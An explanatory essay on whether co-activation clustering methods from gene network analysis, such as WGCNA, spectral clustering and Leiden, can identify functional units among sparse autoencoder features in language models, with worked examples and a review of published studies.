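# Can co-activation module detection find the functional units inside language models?

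## Dictionary features, gene networks and what a functional unit is

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Nobody programs its behaviour by hand; training adjusts an enormous number of numerical weights until the predictions are good. Researchers can inspect what the finished network does internally, but it is hard to understand. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to understand it by splitting the network into parts and working out what each part does. Since 2023, one of the field's main tools has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), which breaks the network's internal activity into thousands of "features". Co-activation module detection groups features that tend to be active together and treats each group, or module, as a candidate for a larger working part. Researchers also call these modules lobes, clusters,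 communities, components or parcels. Biologists have long grouped genes in much the same way. It is still unclear whether the method finds working parts of a language model or only features that happen to turn up in the same texts.

### Activations, neurons and features

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each token separately. Both add their results to a running total, the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts this total into a score for every token that might come next. The numbers computed along the way are the model's internal activations. Even in Pythia-70M, a very small model studied in *Sparse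 Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), the residual stream holds 512 numbers for each token at each layer.

Inside an MLP, each of these numbers is the output of one artificial neuron. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so labelling neurons one at a time is not enough to interpret the model. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer model with 512 MLP neurons and found one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more things than it has neurons by giving each thing its own combination of neurons, which amounts to its own direction in the space of activations. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular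 directions, so if the model uses more, some of them overlap and interfere. Cunningham and colleagues explain that superposition works only if each thing is rarely present, because overlapping directions are then seldom in use at the same time.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network for undoing the overlap. It takes one activation vector x and rewrites it as a sum:

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

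Here b is a constant vector, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i on this token. To get the strengths, the autoencoder multiplies the activation x by a matrix, adds a constant to each result, and replaces anything below zero with zero. The directions form a dictionary, with many more entries than x has numbers. A feature is one entry in that dictionary, along with its strength on each token. Some papers call a feature a "latent".

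With so many directions to choose from, countless different sums would reproduce x equally well, and sparsity is what picks among them. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues used, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + α Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

where x̂ is the reconstruction. The squared term punishes errors. The sum, known as the L1 penalty, puts a price on every unit of feature strength, and α sets the price. The cheap solution is to account for each activation with a handful of features and leave the rest at zero. There is a loophole, in that the autoencoder could lengthen its directions and shrink its strengths, which would lower the bill without using fewer features. Cunningham and colleagues close it by fixing the length of every direction.

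More recent autoencoders impose sparsity directly. *LangFIR* (2026) describes two common designs: TopK, which keeps only the K largest strengths, and JumpReLU, which zeroes any strength that falls below a learned threshold. According to *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), a researcher using these autoencoders has to look at hundreds of active features for a given activation, out of ten thousand to a hundred thousand in the dictionary.

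For example, the procedure gave Bricken and colleagues a feature that fires on Arabic script. That script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Someone examining the model one neuron at a time would have missed this feature, because its direction gives substantial weight to 27 neurons, and the neuron whose activity tracks it best responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

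A feature's activation density is the fraction of tokens in a large corpus on which it is active. Densities vary over several orders of magnitude. In one dictionary, Bricken and colleagues found a cluster of features that fire on roughly one token in a hundred thousand and another cluster that fire on about one in ten million. They could interpret almost all of the more common features and almost none of the rarer ones. They suspect the rarer features are a by-product of training the autoencoder rather than part of the model.

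Neurons may be better units of analysis than this work suggested. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 200 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B were enough to reproduce subject-verb agreement almost perfectly. SAE features did not give a more compact account. The result shows that a few neurons can carry a given behaviour, but not that each neuron has one meaning across all text, so the neuron that responds to both citations and Korean is still a problem. The paper also lists drawbacks of dictionaries: the reconstruction leaves an error that no feature explains, and features can split, or absorb cases that belong to a neighbouring feature. Module detection doesn't require an SAE, because one can also group neurons into modules.

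### Why a flat list invites grouping

A sparse autoencoder produces a long list of features, called a dictionary. For Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the set of autoencoders in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) has 16,384 features for each of 26 layers, a total of 425,984. The model itself has 239,616 MLP neurons, so the dictionary is longer than the list of neurons it was meant to improve on. Dictionaries for larger models have millions of entries. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, point out that people can examine only a small fraction by hand and have no principled way to survey the rest.

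Some features in the list also form obvious families. When Bricken and colleagues enlarged their dictionary from 512 features to 4,096 and then to 16,384, one feature for base64 (a way of writing binary data as letters and digits) became three, and then many more. They call this feature splitting. Of the three, one fires mainly on letters, one on digits, and one on base64 strings that encode ordinary text. A larger dictionary contained over a hundred features for the word "the" in different settings. Someone studying how the model handles base64 would want the whole family, but the list doesn't show which features belong to it.

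If one feature in a small dictionary splits into a family of features in a larger one, no fixed line separates a feature from a group of features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that in the limiting case where two true features always occur together, training on reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate them without further assumptions. A single dictionary entry may therefore already be a module that combines several features.

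Researchers who study one answer at a time also group features. They use attribution graphs, which show the features that contributed to a particular prediction and how those features influenced one another. To make a graph readable, they sort similar features into groups, or "supernodes". Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) report in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* that fully annotating one graph can take one to two researcher-hours. At that rate, sorting a whole dictionary by hand is impractical, which makes a statistical shortcut appealing.

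### Genes that rise and fall together

Geneticists faced a similar list earlier. A gene is a stretch of DNA that the cell can copy into RNA, usually as a step towards making a protein, and the gene's expression is the amount of RNA copied from it. Laboratories can measure the expression of thousands of genes at once and repeat the measurement on many samples, such as different tissues, patients or growing conditions. Two genes are co-expressed if their expression tends to be high in the same samples and low in the same samples, which is usually measured by correlation. Most of what a cell does requires the products of many genes, and cells often control the genes for one task through shared regulators, so co-expression suggests that two genes work together. Biologists call this inference guilt by association and use it mainly on genes whose function is unknown. If nearly all the genes with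 known functions in a co-expressed group help to build proteins, biologists provisionally assign that function to the other genes in the group.

Grouping genes by expression has had some success in identifying shared functions. *Cluster analysis and display of genome-wide expression patterns* (1998) reported that sorting yeast genes by expression brings together genes already known to have similar functions. *Digital expression explorer 2* describes a much larger yeast analysis, which used 5,808 data sets to sort 7,126 genes into ten groups. Genes for translation, the step that builds proteins, were over-represented in one group, and genes for mitochondrial function in another. However, over-representation means only that these genes were more common in a group than expected by chance, not that the whole group shared their function. The largest group contained 3,634 genes, about half the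 total, and is unlikely to have a single function.

Biologists are careful about what the correlations show. In *Gene co-expression analysis for functional classification and gene–disease predictions*, van Dam, Võsa and colleagues (2017) write that co-expressed genes are often active in the same biological processes, but that a co-expression network does not normally reveal causes or distinguish regulatory genes from the genes they regulate. *Metamorphosis and lncRNAs*, a review that recommends guilt by association for RNA molecules of unknown function, says only that highly correlated molecules "may" share a pathway.

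We can apply the idea to a language model by treating features as genes and pieces of text as samples. Weighted gene co-expression network analysis (WGCNA), the most widely used procedure for genes, needs only a table of correlations as input, and we can compute one for features.

### Four standards for a group

People may use any of four standards to claim that a group of features belongs together. The standards are easy to confuse because a good group might well meet all four.

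The easiest property to check is that the members fire together, but this requires deciding whether "together" means on the same token, in the same stretch of text, or across the same prompts. The choice matters for the Arabic features that Bricken and colleagues describe, which often fire in the same passage but on different tokens. In the examples the researchers inspected, the main Arabic feature stays off at the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different Arabic feature fires there instead. Where the model needs two tokens for one Arabic character, one feature fires on the first token and the main feature fires on the last.

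A group may also consist of features with similar meanings. Marcílio-Jr and Eler had a language model write a short description of each of 36,864 features from SmolLM2, another small model, and then placed features with similar descriptions near one another on a map. One region contains punctuation features, including one for periods and ellipses at the ends of sentences and one for a wider range of sentence boundaries. The map does not take into account whether two features fire on the same text, and features with similar meanings may fire on different text. For example, the base64 feature for letters and the one for digits are closely related in meaning but tend to fire on different tokens. The descriptions themselves are usually written by a language model after it sees the passages on which the feature fires most strongly. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature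 Do?*, object that this method is correlational. A description of when a feature fires cannot specify what would change in the model's computation if the feature were off.

Testing whether a group of features is a functional unit requires intervening on it. Removing or amplifying the group should change the output in the way its label predicts, because removing enough of any network will change its output somehow. Cunningham and colleagues ran this kind of test on a single feature that fires on apostrophes. They ablated it, subtracting its contribution from the activation, and the token whose score fell most was "s", as one would expect from a feature that helps the model write "let's". The same test works for groups. A model can complete the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" by first recalling Texas and then its capital, Austin. If a group is correctly labeled "Texas",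 suppressing it should make "Austin" less likely and amplifying it should make "Austin" more likely. Patel and colleagues saw this pattern for groups of that kind on a set of 100 such questions. They had formed the groups by having a language model sort feature descriptions, however, so the result is not evidence that co-activation finds functional units.

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) often found features that draw on the same parts of the input but push the output in opposite directions. If a group mixes such features, their effects partly cancel each other out when someone amplifies the group. *ADAG* therefore groups features that are similar both in what drives them and in what they do to the output. The features in its experiments were MLP neurons. On questions about state capitals, with 16 groups, only 0.1% of the pairs within a group had completely opposed effects, compared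 with 14.4% for k-means clustering on the same measurements.

The remaining standard is that the same group does the same job in new contexts, rather than merely firing in them. A "Texas" group found on the Dallas prompt might work only on that prompt. If it really is how the model uses the concept of Texas, it should also matter when the question names Houston, asks for the governor, or comes in the middle of a story. This needs testing because an attribution graph describes only one prompt and, as Arora and colleagues note in setting out their method, the features that matter and the connections between them may depend on the input.

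A functional unit is a group of features that has the effect its label predicts, including in new contexts. Joint firing and similarity can help identify candidates, but neither is strictly necessary. In the Dallas example, a feature for the city and a later feature that promotes the names of capitals might serve the same computation even though they fire on different tokens and have different descriptions. A method that looks only for features firing on the same token would not put them in the same module.

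### From co-activation to function

Co-activation is a fact about correlation and a functional unit is a matter of cause and effect, so anyone who moves from one to the other relies on an argument, usually unstated. It has four premises:

1. The correlation between the members is not produced by something else.
2. The grouping does not depend on arbitrary settings.
3. The module's central members matter to it, and are not merely frequent.
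4. The group acts as one on the output.

If all four are true of a module, and the effect on the output recurs in new contexts, the module is a functional unit.

The premise about correlation is needed because, as Bricken and colleagues put it, activations reflect both the data and the way the model transforms the data, and a dictionary learned from activations mixes the two. Two features could therefore activate together because the model uses them jointly, or because the things they detect occur together in text. Recipes, for example, contain both quantities and instructions, so features for the two may co-activate even if the model doesn't use them jointly. The premise says that joint use explains the co-activation in the case at hand.

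Researchers who look for co-activation modules have to choose the dictionary size, the corpus, what counts as activating together, the correlation threshold, and the number or size of the modules. If a module is a fact about the model and not a product of these choices, other reasonable choices should produce roughly the same module.

Analysts rely on the premise about central members when they interpret a module. A module may have hundreds of members, so they tend to look at its hubs, the features with the most or the strongest links, and name the module after them. This works if a feature has many links because it is important to the module's function. But a feature with a high activation density has many opportunities to fire alongside others, so it may have many links even if it is unimportant.

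Only the last premise concerns the output. "As one" means that the members must jointly produce what the label predicts, not merely that removing them has some effect. This rules out a group in which one strong feature produces the whole effect and the others could be anything.

Once someone has tested this premise for a single module in enough contexts, the other three premises are almost unnecessary for that module. But no one can find functional units by intervening on every group of features, because a dictionary of 16,384 features contains about 134 million pairs and far more groups of three or more. Co-activation narrows these groups to a short list. The premises about correlation, settings and central members give reasons to trust that list before anyone intervenes, and to trust the modules on it that are never tested.

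## How gene co-expression analysis finds modules, and how it carries over to features

WGCNA takes a table with one row per gene and one column per sample, and produces a list of modules and a score for how well each gene fits each module. *A General Framework for Weighted Gene Co-Expression Network Analysis* (Zhang and Horvath, 2005) describes how to build the network. *WGCNA* (Langfelder and Horvath, 2008) presents a software package for the whole procedure and also recommends it for image data and other large tables of measurements.

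Their example uses liver tissue from female mice. The laboratory had measured gene expression with over 23,000 probes, along with body weight, cholesterol and other traits. The analysis kept the 3,600 genes with the strongest overall links. There were 135 mice, according to *Covariance Regression based on Basis Expansion* (2025), which reuses the data.

### From correlations to links

The procedure begins by computing the Pearson correlation r between every pair of genes across the samples. r is 1 when two genes rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 when they have no linear relationship, and −1 when one falls in exact proportion as the other rises. With 3,600 genes, there are about 6.5 million pairs.

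The researcher then decides what to do with negative correlations. An unsigned network ignores the sign and uses s = |r| as the similarity of two genes, so a gene and one it suppresses can end up in the same module. A signed network uses s = (1 + r)/2, which gives perfect opposites a similarity of 0 and keeps them apart. This formula also gives uncorrelated genes a similarity of 0.5, so a signed network needs a stronger correction in the next step.

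That step turns similarities into links. The obvious way is a hard threshold: link two genes if their similarity is above some cut-off and not otherwise. In his slides on the 2005 paper, Horvath, in *Network Construction*, objects that with a cut-off of 0.8, two genes that correlate at 0.79 count as unconnected. WGCNA uses a soft threshold instead, and raises every similarity to a power:

aᵢⱼ = sᵢⱼ^β

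Here aᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between genes i and j. With β = 6, correlations of 0.79 and 0.80 become links of 0.24 and 0.26, so a small difference in the data stays small in the network. Weak correlations almost vanish, since correlations of 0.9 and 0.5 become links of 0.53 and 0.016, which raises the ratio between them from less than 2 to 34. Researchers usually choose β with a contested rule about how links are distributed across the network.

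### Topological overlap

WGCNA could group genes by these links directly. By default it first replaces each link with a topological overlap, which also takes into account the neighbours that two genes share. Horvath's analogy is a social network, where two people with the same friends are close. The formula is

TOMᵢⱼ = (Σᵤ aᵢᵤ aᵤⱼ + aᵢⱼ) / (min(kᵢ, kⱼ) + 1 − aᵢⱼ)

The sum runs over every other gene u, and each term is large only if u has strong links to both i and j. The numerator adds the direct link aᵢⱼ to this sum. The denominator normalizes the score using the smaller of the two genes' connectivities, where the connectivity kᵢ is the sum of all of gene i's links. If every link were 0 or 1, two genes would score 1 if they were linked and every other neighbour of the less connected gene was also a neighbour of the more connected one. They would score 0 if they were not linked and shared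 no neighbours.

Suppose features 1, 2 and 3 correlate at 0.9 with one another and at 0.5 with feature 4. If β is 6, the links are 0.531 among the first three and 0.016 between each of them and feature 4.

For features 1 and 2, the shared neighbours are 3 and 4. They contribute 0.531 × 0.531 + 0.016 × 0.016, or about 0.283. Each of the two features has a connectivity of 0.531 + 0.531 + 0.016, or about 1.079. The overlap is

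TOM₁₂ = (0.283 + 0.531) / (1.079 + 1 − 0.531) ≈ 0.53

For features 1 and 4, the shared neighbours are 2 and 3, which contribute 2 × 0.531 × 0.016, or about 0.017. Feature 4 has the smaller connectivity, 0.047. The overlap is

TOM₁₄ = (0.017 + 0.016) / (0.047 + 1 − 0.016) ≈ 0.03

In a network this small, the overlaps add little information beyond the links. They matter more when two nodes have a modest link but share many neighbours. Two features that correlate at 0.75 have a link of only 0.18, but if both also correlate at 0.85 with the same ten features, and have no other links, their overlap is 0.34. The overlap therefore helps group features that share many neighbours, even if the link between them is not especially strong.

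### From a tree to modules

The next step is hierarchical clustering, which uses 1 − TOM as the distance between two genes. The algorithm repeatedly joins the two closest genes or groups until everything is in one tree. The usual version, average linkage, defines the distance between two groups as the average distance between their members. In the example, features 1, 2 and 3 join at a height of 0.47 and feature 4 joins them at 0.97.

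Modules are branches of the tree, so the analyst has to choose where to cut it. A cut at any single height between 0.47 and 0.97 would give a module of three features and leave feature 4 on its own. One height rarely suits a whole real tree, because some branches are tighter than others. WGCNA therefore offers Dynamic Tree Cut, which uses the shape of each branch and can cut different branches at different heights. Langfelder and Horvath call the choice of cutting parameters an open research question and recommend checking whether the modules are stable.

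Cutting often produces very similar modules, which the software merges. *Identification of iron metabolism-related genes in coronary heart disease* uses typical settings: a power of 6, at least 30 genes per module, and a merge of any two modules whose summary profiles correlate above 0.75. In the mouse data, the procedure found 18 modules, which the software names after colours. The red and brown modules still had strongly correlated profiles, and Langfelder and Horvath say it is difficult in practice to tell whether such modules are distinct.

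### Summary profiles, hubs and traits

A module's eigengene summarizes its members' expression in a single profile. It is the first principal component of their expression, the weighted average that captures the most joint variation. It has one value per sample, so it shows how active the module was in each mouse.

A gene's membership score is its correlation with the module's eigengene. Genes outside the module also have a score, which is useful because the tree puts each gene either in or out. In the example, the eigengene of the three-feature module weights its members equally and captures 93% of their variation, and each member scores 0.97. Feature 4 scores 0.52, which means it shares about a quarter of its variation with the module. It had looked almost unrelated because the soft threshold reduced its links to the module to only 0.016.

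A module's hubs, its most strongly linked genes, tend to have the highest membership scores. Langfelder and Horvath allow a hub to represent the whole module, but this doesn't establish whether hubs matter to the module's function.

Finally, the researcher correlates the eigengenes with a trait. Testing 18 modules instead of 3,600 genes against body weight greatly reduces the number of chance findings. Three modules stood out in the mice: brown, with 409 genes and a correlation of 0.59 with weight; red, with 221 genes and 0.51; and salmon, with 91 genes and 0.43. The salmon module contained far more genes for making lipids than chance would explain, which is plausible for a module related to weight. But the analysis cannot show whether these genes make mice heavier or being heavy changes the liver. Langfelder and Horvath present such results as hypotheses to be tested with independent data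 or an experiment, and they warn that a module may reflect contaminated tissue or a technical artefact.

A trait can also be associated with a module's activity even if the module's members stay the same. *Introduction to correlation networks* (2023) describes a comparison of people with and without schizophrenia in which the modules contained much the same genes in both groups, but the eigengenes of two modules were associated with the illness. Similarly, a language model might have the same modules whether or not it is misbehaving, with only their activity changing.

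### From genes to features

When the method is applied to features instead of genes, feature strengths replace expression levels. The right replacement for tissue samples is less obvious, and researchers have tried four options.

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom used single tokens, so two features co-activate only if both fire on the same token. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) used blocks of 256 tokens, so two features can co-activate even if they fire at opposite ends of a long paragraph. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared features by how they respond to different tasks, so each task serves as a sample. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) correlated feature strengths across the tokens of one short prompt.

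These choices can produce different modules from the same dictionary. For example, the Arabic features that Bricken and colleagues found fire in the same passages but on different tokens, so they would be strongly linked if each sample were a block of text and almost unlinked if each sample were a token.

For language models, the equivalent of a trait is a behaviour, such as refusing a request or giving a false answer. A mouse has one body weight and one expression level per gene, so the two can be compared directly. A response has one label but hundreds of tokens, and a feature has a different strength on each token. We would first have to reduce a module's activity to one number per response, perhaps the average or the maximum, and the choice could change the result.

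#### Features are almost always off

Genes are usually expressed at some level in most samples of a tissue, whereas features are zero on nearly all tokens. In one layer of Google's Gemma 2 27B, *preliminary results on building graphs from saes* reports about 134 active features per token in a dictionary of roughly 131,000, so the average feature is off on 99.9% of tokens. Two unrelated features that are each active this rarely would both be active on about one token in a million.

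Biologists have a milder version of this problem when they measure single cells, because many genes read as zero in any one cell. According to *All the single cells* (2024), WGCNA is common in studies of whole tissue, and researchers have since adapted it to single cells. One adaptation is hdWGCNA, which pools similar cells before computing correlations and so fills in many of the zeros. *A multi-stage soft computing framework for complex disease modelling and decision support* (2026) applied it to cells from cirrhotic livers. Pooling tokens into blocks has a similar effect, but we can then no longer tell whether two features fired on the same token.

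Because so many activations are zero, most of the information is in whether a feature fired at all. Li and colleagues therefore recorded only that, and compared five measures of how often two features fire together. If feature A fires in 100 of 10,000 blocks of text and feature B fires in 10, the measures give very different scores depending on whether B always fires with A or never does.

| Measure | Definition | B always with A | B never with A |
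|---|---|---|---|
| Simple matching | share of blocks in which both fire or neither does | 0.991 | 0.989 |
| Jaccard | blocks with both, divided by blocks with either | 0.10 | 0 |
| Dice | twice the blocks with both, divided by the sum of the two features' counts | 0.18 | 0 |
| Overlap | blocks with both, divided by the count of the rarer feature | 1 | 0 |
| Phi | Pearson correlation of the two on-or-off variables | 0.31 | −0.003 |

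Simple matching is nearly useless for rare features because it counts being off together as agreement. The overlap coefficient gives a perfect score to any rare feature that fires only where a common one does. Phi is the closest to WGCNA, since it is the same correlation applied to yes-or-no data, but it can reach 1 only if the two features fire equally often. In this example, B never fires without A, yet phi is only 0.31. Raising that to the power β = 6 would shrink the link to 0.001, effectively removing it from the network. A power that suits genes could therefore erase the relationship between a general feature and a more specific one.

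The table also shows that rare features can hardly have a negative correlation. Two features that never fire together get a phi just below zero, so the choice between a signed and an unsigned network matters much less than it does for genes. The signed formula would even do harm, because it gives an unrelated pair a similarity of 0.5 and, with β = 6, a link of 0.016. In a dictionary of 16,384 features, each feature would get a connectivity of about 256 from unrelated features.

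#### Samples are plentiful

Two unrelated genes measured in 135 mice will often show a correlation of about 0.1 by chance, and among 6.5 million pairs a few would reach 0.4. The soft threshold shrinks these chance correlations to almost nothing. They are much less of a concern with a million tokens, where chance correlations between reasonably common features are around 0.001. Very rare features are an exception, because two features that each fire on ten of those million tokens and fire together once have a correlation of 0.1.

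More data doesn't remove correlations that are real but come from the text, such as the one between quantities and instructions in recipes. Also, neighbouring tokens come from the same document, so a million tokens amount to far fewer than a million independent samples.

#### The dictionary is itself an estimate

A mouse's genes are the same whichever method a biologist uses to group them, but an autoencoder's features change with the size of its dictionary. Training also affects co-activation directly, because the L1 penalty favours replacing two features that often fire together with one that covers both. Clarke and colleagues point out that this favours one feature per combination even where the model itself builds the combination from parts. The co-activation network therefore contains only the co-activation that training has not removed.

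#### Layers and interventions

Genes have no counterpart to layers. The residual stream carries information from each layer to the next, so a feature in one layer may correlate almost perfectly with a feature in the following layer because both detect the same content. A co-activation network that spans layers can therefore produce modules made up of one concept repeated many times. Such a module may be useful for tracing the concept through the model, but it is weak evidence that several parts work together.

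Li and colleagues avoided the issue by using a single layer. Deng and colleagues linked only features in adjacent layers, with each link pointing from the earlier layer to the later one. Links in WGCNA have no direction, and the directions Deng and colleagues added come from the order of the layers rather than from evidence that one feature drives the other.

Size is also a problem. The standard software can easily handle a single layer with 16,384 features, but the 425,984 features in all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B form about 91 billion pairs. Langfelder and Horvath provide a shortcut for large data sets that sorts the nodes into rough blocks, finds modules in each block, and then merges modules with similar eigengenes. They say it makes 50,000 genes feasible on an ordinary computer, so analyzing all the layers together would still be difficult.

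Testing whether a module does what its label predicts is much easier in a language model than in an organism. A researcher can ablate a module of features by running the model again with their activations set to zero, whereas a biologist may have to breed or engineer an animal without the module's genes.

### Other ways to group features

Few researchers who study language models build a tree and cut it. They mostly use one of three other methods.

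#### Connected components

The simplest method removes every link below a cut-off and groups features into a module if the remaining links connect them, directly or through other features. In the four-feature example, a cut-off of 0.1 gives a module of three features, and a cut-off of 0.01 gives a module of all four.

Deng and colleagues used this method on Gemma 2 2B. For each token of a prompt, they took the five strongest features in every layer and linked features in adjacent layers if their strengths correlated above 0.9 across the prompt. They then removed features active on more than 1% of the tokens in a large corpus. The groups that remained connected were their modules, which the paper calls components. Clarke and colleagues linked features by Jaccard similarity and searched for a cut-off at which the largest group had at most 200 members.

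The method is fast and doesn't require choosing the number of modules in advance. Its weakness is that a single link is enough to join two groups. If one feature is linked to both a cooking module and a chemistry module, the method merges them, however few other connections they have. Topological overlap partly protects against this, because it gives a low score to a lone link between two groups with no shared neighbours.

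#### Spectral clustering

Spectral clustering aims to divide a network into k parts while cutting as little link strength as possible, relative to the size of each part. Finding the best division is impractical for a large network, so the algorithm solves an easier version. It builds a matrix from the links and takes the eigenvectors that vary least between strongly linked nodes. These give each node a position in a low-dimensional space, where strongly linked nodes lie close together. An ordinary clustering method, usually k-means, then divides the nodes into k groups by position.

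Li and colleagues applied this to a layer-12 dictionary of about 16,000 features from Gemma-2-2B. They used 50,000 documents and repeated the analysis with each of the five measures in the table. They call the modules lobes. The analyst has to choose the number of modules, k, and the algorithm always returns that many, even if the network has no natural divisions. It also assigns every feature to a module, whereas WGCNA can leave a gene unassigned.

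#### Leiden community detection

The Leiden algorithm searches for the grouping with the highest score on some measure of quality. The most common measure is modularity, which adds up, over all pairs of nodes in the same module,

aᵢⱼ − γ kᵢkⱼ / 2m

where 2m is the sum of all the connectivities. The term kᵢkⱼ / 2m is the link we would expect between i and j if every node kept its connectivity but the links fell at random. Two nodes therefore raise the score if their link is stronger than their general connectedness would predict. The resolution γ sets how much stronger, and a higher value gives smaller modules.

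The algorithm starts with every node in its own module and moves one node at a time into whichever neighbouring module raises the score most. When no move helps, it checks each module for internal divisions and splits it into well-connected pieces. It then treats each piece as a single node and repeats the process on the smaller network. The splitting step guarantees that no module contains disconnected parts, which could happen with the older Louvain algorithm.

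Modularity and the tree are both respectable methods, but they can produce different modules from the same correlations. The four-feature example shows this, although a network that small is an extreme case. At γ = 1, the expected link between features 1 and 4 is 0.0154, slightly less than the actual 0.0156. Feature 4 has few links, but all of them go to the other three features, so the best grouping is a single module of four. At γ = 1.1 feature 4 drops out, and at γ = 2 each feature is its own module. WGCNA left feature 4 out at almost any reasonable cut of the tree.

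Leiden visits nodes in random order, so separate runs can also differ. For a gene network, *Uncovering Cellular Resolution in scRNAseq via Unbiased Cell and Gene Network Analysis* (2026) ran Leiden 20 times at each of several resolutions and combined the results into a consensus. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) also used several resolutions, on a network that links neurons if they repeatedly contribute to the same predictions. These links are based on attribution rather than co-activation, so the modules are closer to functional units to begin with.

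Deng and Jin applied Leiden directly to co-activation in *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*. Their nodes were 16,384 features per layer of two small Gemma 3 models, and their data were a million tokens of educational web text. The features came from transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but are trained to predict an MLP's output from its input.

A variant of Leiden replaces the expected link with a fixed number, γ, so a pair raises the score if its link is above γ. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) used a version that allows negative links and applied it to the raw numbers in the residual stream, keeping the 20 strongest correlations for each number. Raw activations are rarely zero, so signs matter there in a way that they don't for sparse features.

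### Relatives of WGCNA in language models

No published study appears to have run the full WGCNA procedure on a language model's features, but the idea has reached the field. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) cites Zhang and Horvath and adopts "guilt-by-association" by name, but it groups model components by how they respond to changes in the data and does not use a feature dictionary.

Evidence about co-activation modules in language models therefore comes from related methods. Deng and colleagues and Clarke and colleagues kept the correlation-like links but used a hard cut-off, the step Zhang and Horvath set out to replace. Li and colleagues kept graded links but fed them directly into spectral clustering, without a soft threshold or topological overlap. Clarke and colleagues came closest to using an eigengene. They collected text that activates a module and ran a principal component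 analysis on its features' activation strengths, but they used the result to map the different combinations in which the features fire, rather than to give the module a single activity score.

*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) is a closer match to gene analysis, but it studies neural networks that process gene expression in single cells, not language models. It trained sparse autoencoders on these networks and linked features by pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of how many times more often two features fire together than they would if they were independent. Using Leiden at a resolution of 1, it found 141 modules across 18 layers. Pointwise mutual information has its own bias. Features A and B from the table fire together 100 times as often as chance predicts, so they count as a very strong pair by this measure, although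 their phi is only 0.31.

Other researchers have changed how features are linked instead of how they are grouped. *Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features* predicts each feature from the others and keeps a link between two features only if one still helps to predict the other after accounting for the rest. This removes some of the indirect correlations that WGCNA would keep. WGCNA's topological overlap does nearly the opposite, because it strengthens the link between features that share neighbours. So if one of these other methods fails, WGCNA could still work on features, though its success on genes doesn't guarantee that it would.

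## Modules found from co-activation alone

Several teams have grouped the features of small language models by which ones fire together, and many of the resulting modules make sense to human readers. Deng and colleagues also removed and amplified their modules to see how the model responded, but most of the other teams did not. Their evidence consists of comparisons with chance, the directions of the features, the texts on which the features fire, and the human cortex.

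### Half a dictionary for code and mathematics

Li and colleagues looked for the broadest groups of features. They recorded which features in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B fired in each 256-token block of documents from the Pile, a large and varied collection of text. About 41 features in this dictionary are active on an average token. They counted a feature only if its strength exceeded 1, and they used at most four blocks from each of 50,000 documents, for a maximum of 200,000 samples.

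With two modules, the dictionary split into roughly equal halves, one firing mainly on code and mathematics and the other on ordinary English. With three, the code and mathematics group remained, while the English features divided into a group for short messages and dialogue, such as chat rooms and parliamentary proceedings, and a group for scientific papers. The code and mathematics group appeared with all five measures of co-activation, so it does not depend on which of them is used.

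The module names come from the documents. Li and colleagues ran another 10,000 documents through the model and noted which module had the largest share of its features firing in each block. They then compared this with the Pile's record of where each document came from. So "code and mathematics" describes the texts in which these features fire, not what the features do.

Li and colleagues define a functional relationship as a tendency to fire together within a document, a weaker meaning than their name for the modules, "functional lobes", might suggest. Neuroscientists use the word "functional" in much the same way. *A Path Already Walked* (2026), which discusses how to borrow network methods from neuroscience, translates the "functional connectivity" of brain regions into activation correlations in a language model. It distinguishes this from "effective connectivity", the influence of one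 part on another.

These modules are so large that they are unlikely to be functional units. A module containing half of this dictionary has about 8,000 features. Writing code involves many tasks, such as matching brackets and keeping track of variable names, and there is no reason to expect thousands of features to do a single job together.

Co-activation over longer stretches of text seems to recover topics well. Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026), in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, applied it to a biology textbook. They discarded features that were not specific to biology, using textbooks on world history and geology for contrast, and linked the remaining features by Jaccard similarity. On the resulting map, material from one chapter fell in one region, and subchapters occupied smaller areas inside it. The filtering had already favoured features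 concentrated in particular chapters, which makes this result a little less impressive. A shared topic could also produce such a map even if the features never worked together. Winnicki and colleagues did not offer the map as an account of the model's computation, and they built a separate graph from a transcoder to trace which features in one layer support which features in the next.

### What 954 standard deviations measure

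Li and colleagues tested their modules statistically by checking in two ways whether features that fire together also point in similar directions in activation space.

For one test, they grouped the features a second time, using only the cosine similarity of their directions. They compared the two groupings using adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for groupings that agree only by chance. The agreement was 954 standard deviations higher than when they shuffled the labels of the direction-based groups.

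The other test used a simple classifier to predict a feature's co-activation module from its direction. The classifier was trained on 80% of the features and scored on the rest. Its accuracy was 74 standard deviations lower with random directions than with the real ones.

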